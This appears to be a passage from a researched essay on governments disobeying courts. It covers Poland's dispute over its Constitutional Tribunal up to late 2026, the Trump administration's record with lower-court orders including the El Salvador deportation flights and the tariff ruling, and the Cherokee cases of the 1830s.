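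The Disciplinary Chamber was harder to remove. PiS had created it in 2017 as part of the Supreme Court, with power to punish judges and to suspend them on reduced pay. The president appointed its members on the recommendation of the National Council of the Judiciary. Judges used to elect most of that council's members, but PiS had given that power to parliament. Since 2018, Poland has appointed judges at every level through the new council, and critics call them "neo-judges".

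In April 2020 the EU court ordered the chamber to stop hearing disciplinary cases. The chamber kept lifting judges' immunity from prosecution, so in July 2021 the EU court issued a broader order. The same day, the captured Constitutional Tribunal ruled that EU interim orders about the organization of Polish courts did not bind Poland, which gave the government a legal reason to disobey the EU court.

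That October the EU court fined Poland €1 million for every day it failed to comply, which Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) calls a record. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission subtracted the fines from the large sums it regularly sends Poland for roads, farms and regional development. It later collected Hungary's fines the same way. The EU was in an unusually strong position for a creditor of a state, but only because it was already paying Poland.

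In July 2022 PiS abolished the Disciplinary Chamber and gave its work to a new Chamber of Professional Responsibility, also within the Supreme Court. The EU court judged this to be partial compliance and halved the fine in April 2023. The fine stopped accumulating in June, when the court gave its final judgment. By then it totalled more than €550 million.

The recovery fund gave the EU more leverage. In June 2022 the EU approved €35.4 billion in grants and loans for Poland but withheld the money until Poland changed its disciplinary system for judges. Fines of €1 million a day would have taken 97 years to reach that sum. Early in 2023 PiS's majority passed a law to meet the conditions, but Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal for review. The review stalled because some of the judges argued that Przyłębska's term as president had expired and refused to sit under her. This deadlock in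 PiS's own court helped keep the money from the government, and the law was still not in force when PiS lost the election that October.

The fines and withheld funds led Poland to change the name and some of the rules of one chamber, but not to restore the old judicial council, settle the position of the neo-judges or change the Constitutional Tribunal. A government that highly values control of the courts will give up the parts of that control that cost it the most money and keep the rest.

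### Two European rulings on the Tribunal

Both European courts eventually ruled on the Tribunal itself. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which belongs to the Council of Europe, not the EU, decided a case brought by a turf grower. Wild animals had damaged the company's crop, and it had challenged the compensation rules before the Tribunal. One judge on the Tribunal's panel had been elected to a seat that was already filled, so the Strasbourg court held that the company had not been heard by a "tribunal established by law".

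In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice went further and held that the Tribunal had broken EU law in two 2021 decisions that denied the authority of European rulings. According to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?*, it also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of irregularities in the choice of judges in 2015 and of Przyłębska in 2016. The ruling came ten years after the understudies took their oaths. The Court said Poland had a duty to repair the Tribunal, but the Court could not itself remove or appoint judges.

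### Why a new government could not undo it

A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December 2023 and promised to restore the rule of law. It had 248 seats, enough to pass laws but fewer than the 276 needed to override a presidential veto when every member votes. The justice minister, Adam Bodnar, proposed new rules to keep active politicians off the Tribunal and give it a fresh start. President Duda sent the bills to the Tribunal for review, which stopped them from becoming law. Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, then won the presidency in 2025. According to Review of Democracy, his victory meant that the coalition could no longer reform the Tribunal through ordinary legislation.

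PiS had captured the Tribunal with only an ordinary majority, but the government that replaced it could not repair the court with one. In Hungary, the Tisza party removed five constitutional judges within five months of its election victory, while PiS's judges lasted much longer. A captured court whose judges serve long terms can therefore be fairly good protection for a party that expects to lose narrowly.

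The EU gave up much of its leverage. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, after Tusk's government presented a reform plan but before parliament had enacted it. Withholding the money for longer might not have helped, because the president and the Tribunal were blocking the laws, and neither has to balance the budget. The Strasbourg court had also suspended some 1,600 Polish cases to give the new government time, but has since resumed them. The justice minister puts the likely damages at more than €12 million, according to Antena 3's *„Ne confruntăm cu Armaghedonul”. Polonia riscă să plătească milioane de euro*, whereas Poland's earlier fines exceeded that amount every two weeks.

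Tusk's government ignored the Tribunal. For two years its parliamentary majority left vacant seats empty, and from March 2024 the government stopped printing the Tribunal's rulings. By November 2026, 85 rulings were unpublished. The government argues that unlawfully chosen judges and presidents have compromised the whole institution, and the European rulings support much of this. But PiS had also refused to print rulings in 2016 because, in its view, the judges had not formed a proper court. In December 2024 the Venice Commission suggested a more careful approach, publishing the defective rulings with a note explaining their legal status.

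### Two oaths out of six

By early 2026 the Tribunal had six empty seats, and the coalition changed its mind. Brussels Signal's *Polish ruling majority defies president taking oath of office from disputed judges* (2026) attributes the change to the prospect of further vacancies, which would let the coalition's nominees form a majority by the end of the year. The Sejm elected six judges on 13 March.

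On 1 April Nawrocki took the oaths of two of the six judges, Dariusz Szostek and Magdalena Bentkowska. He did not invite the other four, citing serious flaws in their election, although the Sejm had elected all six on the same day. On 9 April the four took their oaths in the parliament building and sent them to Nawrocki's office. The Tribunal's president was by now Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to PiS. He refused to accept the four when they arrived for work that day, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court rejects four new judges amid standoff* (2026).

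On 12 May the Tribunal ruled that the president did not have to swear in judges chosen by parliament, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026). It had ruled the opposite in 2015. But that month the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to stop obstructing the four judges while it considered their case. Nawrocki's office questioned the court's authority to intervene.

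The Sejm had elected eight judges by September, and Nawrocki had accepted three. Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk, was the latest he left waiting. The president's office said Berek had not proved he had the required experience as a legal adviser. His nomination made it harder for the government to claim that it wanted to take politics out of the Tribunal.

On 13 October, the Venice Commission published an opinion on the oaths. It called the president's role ceremonial and said that he should swear in the judges promptly, without claiming a right to check the Sejm's procedure. If he refused or delayed, the judges should be able to take their oaths without him, provided that they used the required words, someone verified the act and the president received the oath. TVN24's *Komisja Wenecka* quotes these conditions in full. The opinion does not bind Poland. An adviser to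 Nawrocki replied that the president had never formally refused anyone and that the Tribunal's problems needed a broader solution, according to UA.News' *Venice Commission adopts opinion on judges’ oaths in Poland*.

### The takeover of 30 October

On Friday 30 October a group of the judges elected that year entered the Tribunal under guard. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, ordered a one-month suspension of Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for obstructing the Tribunal's work. She then took charge as the judge with the longest judicial career. Police surrounded the building as protesters gathered. Tusk said that restoring the rule of law required "decisive action", while Sochański and opposition politicians called the events a coup, according to Meduza's *Poland’s constitutional court chief suspended amid escalating judicial standoff* (2026). Nawrocki abandoned a visit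 to Senegal, flew home and in the early hours went to the Tribunal, where he and some of the judges jostled each other at the entrance.

Święczkowski and Sochański appealed to the Supreme Court. On 6 November the court said it had no jurisdiction and passed the case to the Tribunal. On 10 November the Supreme Court's Chamber of Professional Responsibility decided that it did have jurisdiction and annulled both suspensions. PiS had set up this chamber in 2022 to satisfy the EU, and neo-judges made the decision, as naTemat's *2 orzeczenia w 96 godzin. Sąd Najwyższy pękł w sprawie Święczkowskiego* points out. Korwin-Piotrowska answered that only the Tribunal's disciplinary court could review her orders.

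Święczkowski planned to show the ruling to the officer commanding the police outside. One Supreme Court judge, Aleksander Stępkowski, thought the Tribunal should let both men return but admitted that nobody knew what orders the police would receive. Another, Michał Laskowski, thought the ruling was unlawful. TASR's *V Poľsku zrušil nariadenie o pozastavení činnosti ústavných sudcov* reports both judges' views. The police kept the two men out.

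Each side has continued to obtain rulings since then. In mid-November an assembly of the judges now running the Tribunal lifted Święczkowski's immunity, so prosecutors can charge him with, among other things, excluding lawfully elected judges. On 26 November a three-member disciplinary court of the Tribunal held that the October order was lawful and suspended him for 12 months, according to OKO.press's *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026). On 2 December Korwin-Piotrowska called another assembly for 17 December to consider a further charge over the use of Pegasus spyware. Święczkowski regards her leadership and these assemblies as usurpation (RMF24's *Korwin-Piotrowska zwołuje zgromadzenie w sprawie Święczkowskiego. Jest data*).

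### The case for each side

The dispute about the oaths is over the meaning of the Polish word *wobec*. A statute of November 2016, which PiS passed, says that a new judge takes the oath *wobec* the president. The word can mean "in the presence of" or "towards". Nawrocki's side reads it as "in the presence of" and argues that judges who took the oath elsewhere gave up their seats. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, argues that the word no longer has to mean face to face.

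Nawrocki's reading of the word is more natural, but the government has the better constitutional argument, because the constitution lets the Sejm choose the judges. If the president could refuse an oath whenever he disliked a nominee or the procedure, an ordinary statute would give him a veto over who sits on the court, which is the effect Duda's refusals had in 2015.

Sadurski (2026), in *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means*, defends the Venice Commission's opinion on wider grounds. He argues that strictly obeying rules the old government wrote to keep power after losing an election would perpetuate an unacceptable situation. This argument is dangerous because every new majority can describe its predecessor's rules that way.

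The suspension has a weaker legal basis than the oaths. Korwin-Piotrowska relied on article 130 of the law on ordinary courts, under which a court's president can suspend a judge for up to a month until a disciplinary court decides. She reasoned that Święczkowski could not act against himself or choose who would, so the power must pass to the judge who stands in for him, who under the Tribunal's statute is the longest-serving one. She also appealed to a state of "higher constitutional necessity", because the Tribunal could not function while he kept elected judges out.

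The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had long criticized the captured Tribunal, doubted this. It agreed that the president had no right to block the judges. But the longest-serving judge stands in only if the presidency is vacant or the president cannot name a substitute, and neither was true on 30 October. The foundation wrote that appealing to necessity amounts to admitting that no clear legal basis exists. It also warned that a future Sejm could elect someone with a long judicial career, who would then suspend the Tribunal's leaders and take control (TVN24's *Kryzys w Trybunale. Helsińska Fundacja Praw Człowieka ma wątpliwości*).

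Six members of the foundation's supervisory council resigned, including Rzepliński and Sadurski. Another of the six, Hanna Machińska, said that the legal basis was clear and that the foundation had not looked closely enough at the causes of the crisis, according to TVN24's *Rezygnacje w Helsińskiej Fundacji Praw Człowieka. Przez stanowisko w sprawie TK*. The government's supporters can also say that it tried the ordinary route first, since Żurek had asked the Tribunal to lift Święczkowski's immunity and the Tribunal had refused. The refusal explains why the government wanted another way, but it does not create the missing legal rule, and the foundation seems to be right based on the wording of the statute.

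The assembly that Korwin-Piotrowska convened has a similar problem. It needed two-thirds of the judges, or ten on a court of 15, but only eight came. Her supporters exclude the two suspended leaders and the last remaining understudy, which leaves 12 judges and lowers the quorum to eight. The assembly therefore had a quorum only if the suspensions were valid.

The foundation supports a "constitutional reset" proposed by another Polish foundation. Parliament would end every current judge's term and fill all the seats under new election rules, written so that no single party could take over the Tribunal. This would need a two-thirds majority in the Sejm and therefore PiS's votes. It would also conflict with a December 2024 opinion in which the Venice Commission warned that dismissing all the sitting judges would violate European standards on their tenure.

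### Which court to obey

In Poland each camp can cite a ruling in its favour, and each says that the judges who ruled for the other side are not legitimate judges. This makes it less clear than in most cases of disobedience which court the government is disobeying.

| Disputed point | For the new judges | For Święczkowski's side | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the president keep out judges elected by the Sejm? | European Court of Human Rights, interim order, May 2026 | Constitutional Tribunal, 12 May 2026 | Four stayed out until 30 October |
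| Is Święczkowski suspended? | Tribunal's disciplinary court, 26 November 2026 | Supreme Court chamber, 10 November 2026 | Police kept him out |
| Do the captured Tribunal's rulings count? | EU Court of Justice, which found it not independent, December 2025 | Supreme Court, 18 November 2026 | The government left 85 unpublished |

Another ruling cannot easily settle this dispute. The Supreme Court tried to settle it on 18 November with a resolution that only judges who had taken the oath in the president's presence could issue valid Tribunal rulings, and that these rulings took effect even if the government refused to publish them (Notes from Poland, *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026). Żurek replied that the resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it.

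Officials who only want to follow the law now have to decide what the law is. In mid-November Poland's central bank received conflicting documents about who represented the Tribunal, and it froze the court's accounts. Paweł Szałamacha, a board member who had been a finance minister in Szydło's PiS government, said the bank took no part in political disputes. Tusk's government arranged to pay the Tribunal through a state-owned bank, according to The Insider's *Премьер Польши одобрил новую схему финансирования Конституционного трибунала*. The police, who answer to the interior minister, followed the court the government recognized.

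A prudent official would also consider who might prosecute him later. Suppose a police commander expects to lose 10 if the side he disobeyed wins the parliamentary election due in 2027, and nothing if it loses. If he thinks the government has a 60 per cent chance of winning, his expected loss is 4 if he obeys its court and 6 if he obeys the rival court. If that chance falls to 40 per cent, he does better to obey the rival court, although neither the law nor the rulings have changed. Courts restrain governments only when officials expect each other to obey the same judges. Once they no longer do, an official has reason to obey whichever court is backed by the side he expects to hold power.

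Public backlash does not work well here either. Voters can punish a government for ignoring a court if they broadly agree that it did, but both camps in Poland say they are defending the constitution, and their supporters believe them. Warsaw's annual Independence Day march on 11 November, attended mostly by conservatives, turned into a rally for Nawrocki and against Tusk. Szczerbiak sees a risk of lasting "legal dualism", in which a court's authority depends on political allegiance.

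This harms ordinary litigants. Korwin-Piotrowska, who is hardly a neutral source, says that the Tribunal under Święczkowski did not decide a single citizen's constitutional complaint in 2026 (Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026)). People who won earlier are not much better off. A person who lost a lawsuit can normally ask to reopen it after the Tribunal strikes down the law behind the judgment. The Supreme Court says that the Tribunal's ruling took effect even if the government never published it, but the justice minister disagrees. Getting a new hearing in such a case may therefore depend on which judge receives the request.

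## The US government and lower-court orders, 2025–2026

American officials agree that the Supreme Court has the last word, whereas Polish officials no longer agree on which court does. But most orders against the US government come from lower courts. A single judge in one of the 94 federal district courts can halt a policy within days. The government can then go to an appeals court and, if it loses, ask the Supreme Court to step in. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration has mostly obeyed the Supreme Court, but district judges have repeatedly found it violating their orders.

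### What the Associated Press counted

In May 2026 the Associated Press published a review of court records from the administration's first 15 months, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. The review found that district judges had ruled that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Judges had also identified more than 250 failures to comply in individual immigration cases, such as detaining people past their court-ordered release dates.

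Many of the 31 cases involved evasion. Judge William Smith, for example, had barred the Department of Homeland Security from making states' disaster funding depend on their help with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition in some grants and added that it would apply only if a higher court overrode Smith's order. Smith called this "ham-handed" and said the department was trying to bully the states. In a case about refugee admissions, another judge accused government lawyers of "hallucinating new text" in an appeals court's order.

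According to the summary carried by WTOP, a Washington radio station, AP started with cases that nonpartisan watchdog groups had compiled, added others from media reports and checked them against court records. The method is reliable for the cases it found, but it misses violations that nobody noticed or complained about. AP also left out four cases in which judges criticized the government's response without clearly finding a violation.

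The one-in-eight figure implies that courts had blocked the administration in roughly 250 lawsuits, so in most of them no judge found a violation. But an order about one small grant counts as much as an order about mass deportation, so the figure doesn't show that the government usually obeyed when it mattered. The comparison with earlier presidents is also rough. Legal scholars and former judges told AP that they could recall at most a few violations in a full four-year term, but nobody had counted those terms the same way. Trump's administration also faced more than 700 lawsuits, which gave it more orders to violate. Even so, the difference between a few violations and 31 is too large to attribute to poor memory.

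Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of them, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. The administration and its critics draw opposite conclusions from those 15 cases. A White House spokesperson said that higher courts had overturned "unlawful" rulings and that the administration would continue to comply with lawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning".

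Critics reply that a party must obey an order until a court suspends or overturns it, even if the judge was wrong. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration resume deporting people to countries other than their own, after a district judge had found it violating his order on these deportations. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that each time the Court "rewards noncompliance" it further erodes respect for courts. The critics have the stronger argument about obedience. The 15 decisions are some evidence that district judges overreached, but a government that ignores an order in March cannot know that it will win in June. The judges who confirmed violations were appointed by presidents of both parties, 22 by Democrats and seven by Republicans.

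### How contempt works

A judge who believes someone has disobeyed an order can hold that person in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force obedience through penalties such as a daily fine or jail until the person complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and a conviction requires proof that the order was clear and that the person violated it on purpose.

Both kinds of contempt depend on people who work for the president. The US Marshals, who make arrests for the federal courts, belong to the Justice Department. For criminal contempt, the judge normally asks the same department to prosecute. If it declines, the judge must appoint another lawyer. But the president can pardon someone convicted of criminal contempt, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff.

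The Justice Department now disputes judges' power to appoint outside prosecutors. The question arose in Chicago, where Judge April Perry was examining whether prosecutors had misled her in a case against six protesters that the government later dropped. She asked William Baude, who had defended the legality of much of Roosevelt's 1935 plan, to advise her. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Showdown This Week*, a commentary sharply critical of the administration, reports that he concluded judges can appoint and supervise such prosecutors. Baude argued that courts need this power most when the executive branch is accused, because it would otherwise be investigating itself.

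The threat of contempt can get officials to obey a court even when no one goes to jail. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor who studied decades of disputes between courts and federal agencies, found in 2018 that higher courts almost always blocked fines or imprisonment. Officials still feared the disgrace of being found in contempt.

A case from Colorado in autumn 2026 supports him. Judge Charlotte Sweeney had ordered immigration authorities to release Ramon Quintero Alvarez. On 27 October officers released him from the detention centre and rearrested him moments later. An official testified on 4 November that she thought the brief release satisfied the order. By 9 November ICE had abandoned such rearrests, which had affected about 18 cases. Sweeney found the officials in contempt but imposed no further penalty because they had stopped, according to International Business Times UK's *ICE Rearrest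 Practice Exposed as Judge Finds Officials in Contempt*.

The officials in that case had to explain themselves under oath within two weeks. Contempt proceedings don't always produce answers so quickly. In October a Pennsylvania judge held three senior officials in civil contempt over another rearrest. *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the authorities had repeatedly failed to give the judge information about the rearrest.

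### The flights to El Salvador

The best-known contempt case has been going on since March 2025. On 14 March, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, and ordered officials to detain and deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The next morning, lawyers for five detainees in Texas sued in Washington. An appeals panel later described that day's events in *In re* (Rao, Walker and Childs, 2026).

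At 9:40 a.m. District Judge James Boasberg barred the government for 14 days from deporting the five, and officials took them back to their detention centre. At 5 p.m. he held a hearing on whether to protect everyone in the same position. He asked the government's lawyer whether any deportations were planned for the next day or two. The lawyer did not know. Boasberg adjourned until 6 p.m. to let him find out, and two planes took off during the break.

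When the hearing resumed, Boasberg told the lawyer that any plane carrying these people had to return to the United States, even if it was already in the air. His written order, issued shortly afterwards, only barred the government from "removing" members of the group. The planes continued to El Salvador and landed several hours later. The authorities there held most of the detainees in a notorious prison for about four months. CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights* reports that the government deported more than 200 Venezuelans under the Act that month, most of whom had no apparent criminal record.

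In April 2025 the Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's order, ruling that the detainees should have brought a different kind of lawsuit in Texas, where the government was holding them. Boasberg accepted that he could no longer enforce the order through civil contempt, but reasoned that he could still refer officials for criminal contempt because they had to obey the order while it was in force.

| Date | Court | What it did |
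|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Boasberg | Found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt |
| August 2025 | Three appeals judges | Cancelled that finding by 2 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Full appeals court | Declined to rehear the case, which left Boasberg free to continue |
| December 2025 | Three appeals judges | Put his inquiry on hold |
| April 2026 | Three appeals judges | Ordered him to end it, by 2 votes to 1 |
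| June 2026 | Full appeals court | Cancelled the April decision but kept the inquiry on hold |
| September 2026 | Full appeals court | Heard three hours of argument |

The government named Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, as the person who decided to hand over the detainees. Boasberg wanted to know whether she had knowingly violated his order, and planned to question a current government lawyer and a former one, Erez Reuveni. Reuveni has alleged that a senior Justice Department official told colleagues the administration intended to ignore court orders (Cole, 2026, *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials*). The official, now a federal appeals judge, denies it.

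In the April 2026 decision, Rao wrote for herself and Walker that the written order was too unclear to support a criminal charge because it did not mention transferring custody. They reasoned that the government had already named the responsible official, so further questions would only intrude on national security decisions. The detainees' lawyers objected in the ACLU's *Contempt Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the ruling shielded officials from any inquiry, whether by a judge or a prosecutor.

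The argument that the order was unclear is a respectable defence to a criminal charge, but a much less convincing explanation of what officials did that evening. If they were unsure whether "removing" covered people who had left the country but were still in American custody, they could have asked the judge who had just told them to bring the planes back.

In June the full D.C. Circuit set aside the April decision and agreed to rehear the case (*In re*, 2026). At the hearing on 29 September many judges seemed sceptical of the government, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). Brett Shumate, for the Justice Department, said the department always advises officials to obey court orders and that "the government in this case did comply". Judge Cornelia Pillard said the case was really about whether courts are "at the mercy of the executive".

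The court had not announced a decision by early December, almost 21 months after the flights. The order had already failed on the first night to protect the people on the planes. Even if Boasberg wins, he will only be able to resume the questioning and perhaps refer someone for prosecution.

### Bond hearings and rulings that reach too few people

The dispute over bond hearings involved far more people. Earlier administrations generally let immigrants arrested inside the country ask for release on bond while they fought deportation. Officials could still detain those who were dangerous or likely to flee. In 2025 the administration began to argue that a 1996 law requires it to detain anyone who entered illegally, however long ago. Critics say the requirement was meant mainly for people stopped at or near the border.

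In December 2025 Sunshine Sykes, a district judge in California, ruled that the policy was illegal in a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same situation. A top Justice Department official insisted that her ruling was not binding, and the administration kept denying hearings around the country. The department can do this because immigration judges are its employees, not members of the independent judiciary.

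The official's position had some technical basis. Sykes had issued a declaratory judgment, which states what the law is but does not order anyone to do anything. American courts have long assumed that the government will follow such a judgment without being forced to. Antonin Scalia, later a conservative Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1985 that a declaratory judgment against federal officers is in practice equivalent to an order. If the government stops following these judgments voluntarily, judges have to issue a second ruling to get the same result.

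Judge Sykes issued her second ruling in February 2026 and accused officials of seeking "to erode any semblance of separation of powers". In March an appeals court blocked the ruling, finding that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide.

The reach of a district judge's ruling had become a central question after *Trump v. CASA*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. Several judges had issued universal injunctions against Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Such injunctions stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue them and should protect only the people who sued. It left class actions available and did not decide whether judges can still set aside a federal regulation for everyone.

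There are good reasons for such a limit. With universal injunctions, opponents of a policy could sue in several districts and needed only one sympathetic judge to stop it everywhere. Presidents of both parties had complained about this. But the limit also lets a government lose repeatedly and keep most of its policy. Suppose a detention policy affects 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 manage to sue and 1,800 win. If officials obey all 1,800 orders, their compliance rate is 100 per cent, yet 8,200 people remain in detention without a hearing.

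Detainees filed thousands of individual petitions over bond hearings, and hundreds of district judges rejected the government's reading of the 1996 law. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration’s mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026) reports that most appeals courts that considered the question also rejected it, but two agreed with the government. One of the two covers Texas, which holds more immigration detainees than any other state. A detainee normally has to sue where the government is holding him, so officials have some influence over which court's reading of the law applies.

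The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the split had produced an "unworkable patchwork". On 1 October 2026 the Court agreed to decide the question in the case of a Brazilian man, Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha. He had been living in the country for some twenty years before agents detained him, following a traffic stop in Massachusetts. According to The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (2026), the justices should rule by the end of June 2027. If they rule against the policy, the government will have used it for almost two years.

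### The ruling against the tariffs

The administration behaved differently when it lost in the Supreme Court on one of Trump's favourite policies. In 2025 he had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorize tariffs. Trump had appointed two of the six justices in the majority.

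Trump attacked the justices unusually harshly, but he signed an order the same day to end the emergency tariffs, and customs officers stopped collecting them within days. He also announced a new 10 per cent tariff on most imports under a different law, from 1974. This law allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, but for no more than 150 days unless Congress extends them.

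The Court had ruled only on what the 1977 law allows, and the new tariff relied on the 1974 law, which has its own limits, though it resembled evasion because it replaced much of what the Court had taken away. Congress had restored much of Roosevelt's farm programme in a similar way in 1936. Several states sued over the separate question of whether the tariff met the 1974 law's conditions.

The government stopped collecting the tariffs almost immediately after the Supreme Court's ruling, but the Court did not explain how importers were to get their money back, and Trump predicted years of litigation. In March the Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes, ordered refunds for importers generally, not just those who had sued. A customs official told that court that the government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers and could not process the refunds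 at once. In April, two months after the Supreme Court's ruling, the customs agency opened an online system for refund claims.

The administration has not always obeyed the Supreme Court so promptly. In April 2025 the Court upheld an order to "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom officials had deported to El Salvador by mistake. The government argued that the order required little more than removing domestic obstacles to his return. It brought him back in June to face criminal charges.

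### Why officials treat the courts differently

Vanberg's model, in which governments evade rulings when voters are unlikely to notice, explains part of this. Few people follow a dispute about the terms of a school grant or one man's release date, while a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs is front-page news. But the flights to El Salvador also made the front page, and officials did not turn them back. Many of Trump's voters wanted those deportations, so the publicity may have lost him little support, much as in the Bavarian crucifix case.

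The possibility of appeal seems to matter as much as publicity. In the earlier illustration of Vanberg's model, the government did better to evade an order if the chance of a backlash was below one in three. Suppose voters would notice 60 per cent of violations, but half of those they noticed would cause no backlash because a higher court had sided with the government. The chance of a backlash is then 30 per cent, so the government does better to evade the order. When the Supreme Court issues the order, no higher court can excuse the violation, so the chance stays at 60 per cent and the government does better to comply. Higher courts' decisions in 15 of AP's 31 lawsuits suggest that officials had good reason to expect higher courts to side with them, although the first violations came before they could have known how often that would happen.

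The Supreme Court is also more useful to the administration than any district judge. It limited universal injunctions, cancelled Boasberg's order and let other disputed policies continue during appeals. In Whittington's model, such favourable rulings give a president a reason not to attack a court. Openly defying the Supreme Court would weaken its rulings in his favour, because states, companies and lower-court judges might feel free to ignore those too.

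When Solicitor General John Sauer argued *CASA* in May 2025, he said the administration would respect the Supreme Court's decisions. He said it generally followed appeals court decisions too, but he did not promise that it would in every case.

Political insurance explains less, because a party that expected to lose office would want district judges to be strong when its opponents took power, and the administration has done little to keep them strong. Its officials may also believe, as they say, that many district judges exceed their powers and that the Supreme Court does not. If officials felt a duty to obey the Supreme Court but not the lower courts, that would produce the same pattern as calculation.

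The tariff case is the best evidence that the Supreme Court can restrain this administration, because the government gave up something it badly wanted. But the importers who won were unusually well placed to enforce the ruling. They had customs records of every payment, could afford good lawyers, and would have noticed at once if the government had kept collecting the tariffs. A detainee whom officers rearrest on the pavement has much less chance of enforcing a ruling, even if he wins in the same courts.

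## Court rulings won by outsiders against powerful states

The importers who defeated Trump's tariffs were mostly American companies, whose owners and employees vote in American elections. Native American nations and foreign states have also won cases against the United States, though they usually had no votes to use against a government that ignored the ruling. Foreign creditors have had more success against weaker states, such as Argentina.

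### The Cherokee Nation and Georgia

In the treaty of Hopewell (1785), the Cherokee Nation accepted the protection of the United States, and in the treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Nation's remaining lands. But in 1802 the federal government promised Georgia that it would buy out Indian land titles within the state as soon as it peaceably could. Unlike Georgians, the Cherokee had no part in choosing members of Congress or the president.

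In 1827 the Cherokee set up a constitutional government and declared that nobody could remove them without their consent. Georgia responded with laws that annexed their land, abolished their government and courts, and provided for distributing the land to white citizens. The Cherokee sued, but in 1831 the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction. Only a foreign state could have brought the suit, and Chief Justice John Marshall called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation". Georgia had already ignored the Court once, when it executed a Cherokee man, George Tassels, while his appeal was before the justices (Longaker, *Andrew Jackson and the Judiciary*, 1956).

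The Cherokee then won through the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont who advised Cherokee leaders. Georgia had made it a crime for white people to live on Cherokee land without a state licence, which required an oath to uphold Georgia's laws. Worcester refused to apply. A Georgia judge first released him because he was also the local federal postmaster, so the governor persuaded the federal government to dismiss him, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*. In September 1831 a Georgia court sentenced Worcester and another missionary, Elizur Butler, to four years of hard labour. Lawyers hired by the Cherokee Nation appealed.

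On 3 March 1832 the Supreme Court ruled for the missionaries. Marshall's opinion, reproduced on the legal website Justia, described Cherokee territory as a place "in which the laws of Georgia can have no force". The order was much narrower. The National Archives' *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution*, addressed to Georgia's Superior Court, reversed Butler's conviction, ended the proceedings against him and released him from the charge. It did not require anything of the president or tell Georgia to leave Cherokee land.

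The Nation's newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, at first assumed that Georgia would yield, but the state refused to free the two men. The justices' annual term was ending, and the Court could do nothing more for most of a year, until they met again in early 1833. The paper soon had to explain to its readers that a federal writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a prisoner before a judge, could not help the men because it covered only people held under federal authority.

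President Andrew Jackson did not intervene. Vladeck, in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*, considers the line often attributed to him, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it," almost certainly apocryphal, because nobody recorded it at the time and the federal government was not a party to the case. Goranson (2025), in *now let him enforce it*, found the quotation in the New York Tribune of November 1861, 29 years after the ruling. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley printed it in a book in 1864 and named a former congressman as his source. Jackson did write to a friend in April 1832 that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia obey it.

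Longaker still calls this presidential defiance. An 1802 statute let the president use troops to remove intruders from Indian land, and Longaker thinks Jackson would have found a way to enforce the ruling if he had wanted to. Vladeck has the better argument about the judgment, which bound only Georgia, and Georgia disobeyed it. But the treaties also required Jackson to protect the Cherokee, and when he failed to do so, the federal government broke its promise to them without disobeying a court order.

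Jackson's motives were mostly political. He wanted to move all the southeastern nations across the Mississippi, and he was about to run for re-election with strong support in Georgia. He also needed Georgia's help against South Carolina, where many politicians claimed that a state could nullify federal law. They hoped that he would send troops to Georgia and push it onto their side. Jackson told his secretary of war that the federal government could enforce its laws only against individuals, not against a state. But when South Carolina declared the federal tariff void in November 1832, he threatened to use force. Longaker therefore calls his constitutional argument about Georgia "largely feeble rationalization".

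The conflict with South Carolina led to the missionaries' release from prison. Jackson's side persuaded Georgia's governor that freeing Worcester would distance the state from nullification, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cherokee Indian Cases*. Georgia repealed the licence law, and in January 1833 the missionaries accepted a pardon. The Cherokee's own lawyers persuaded them to stop suing, to avoid splitting the alliance against South Carolina.

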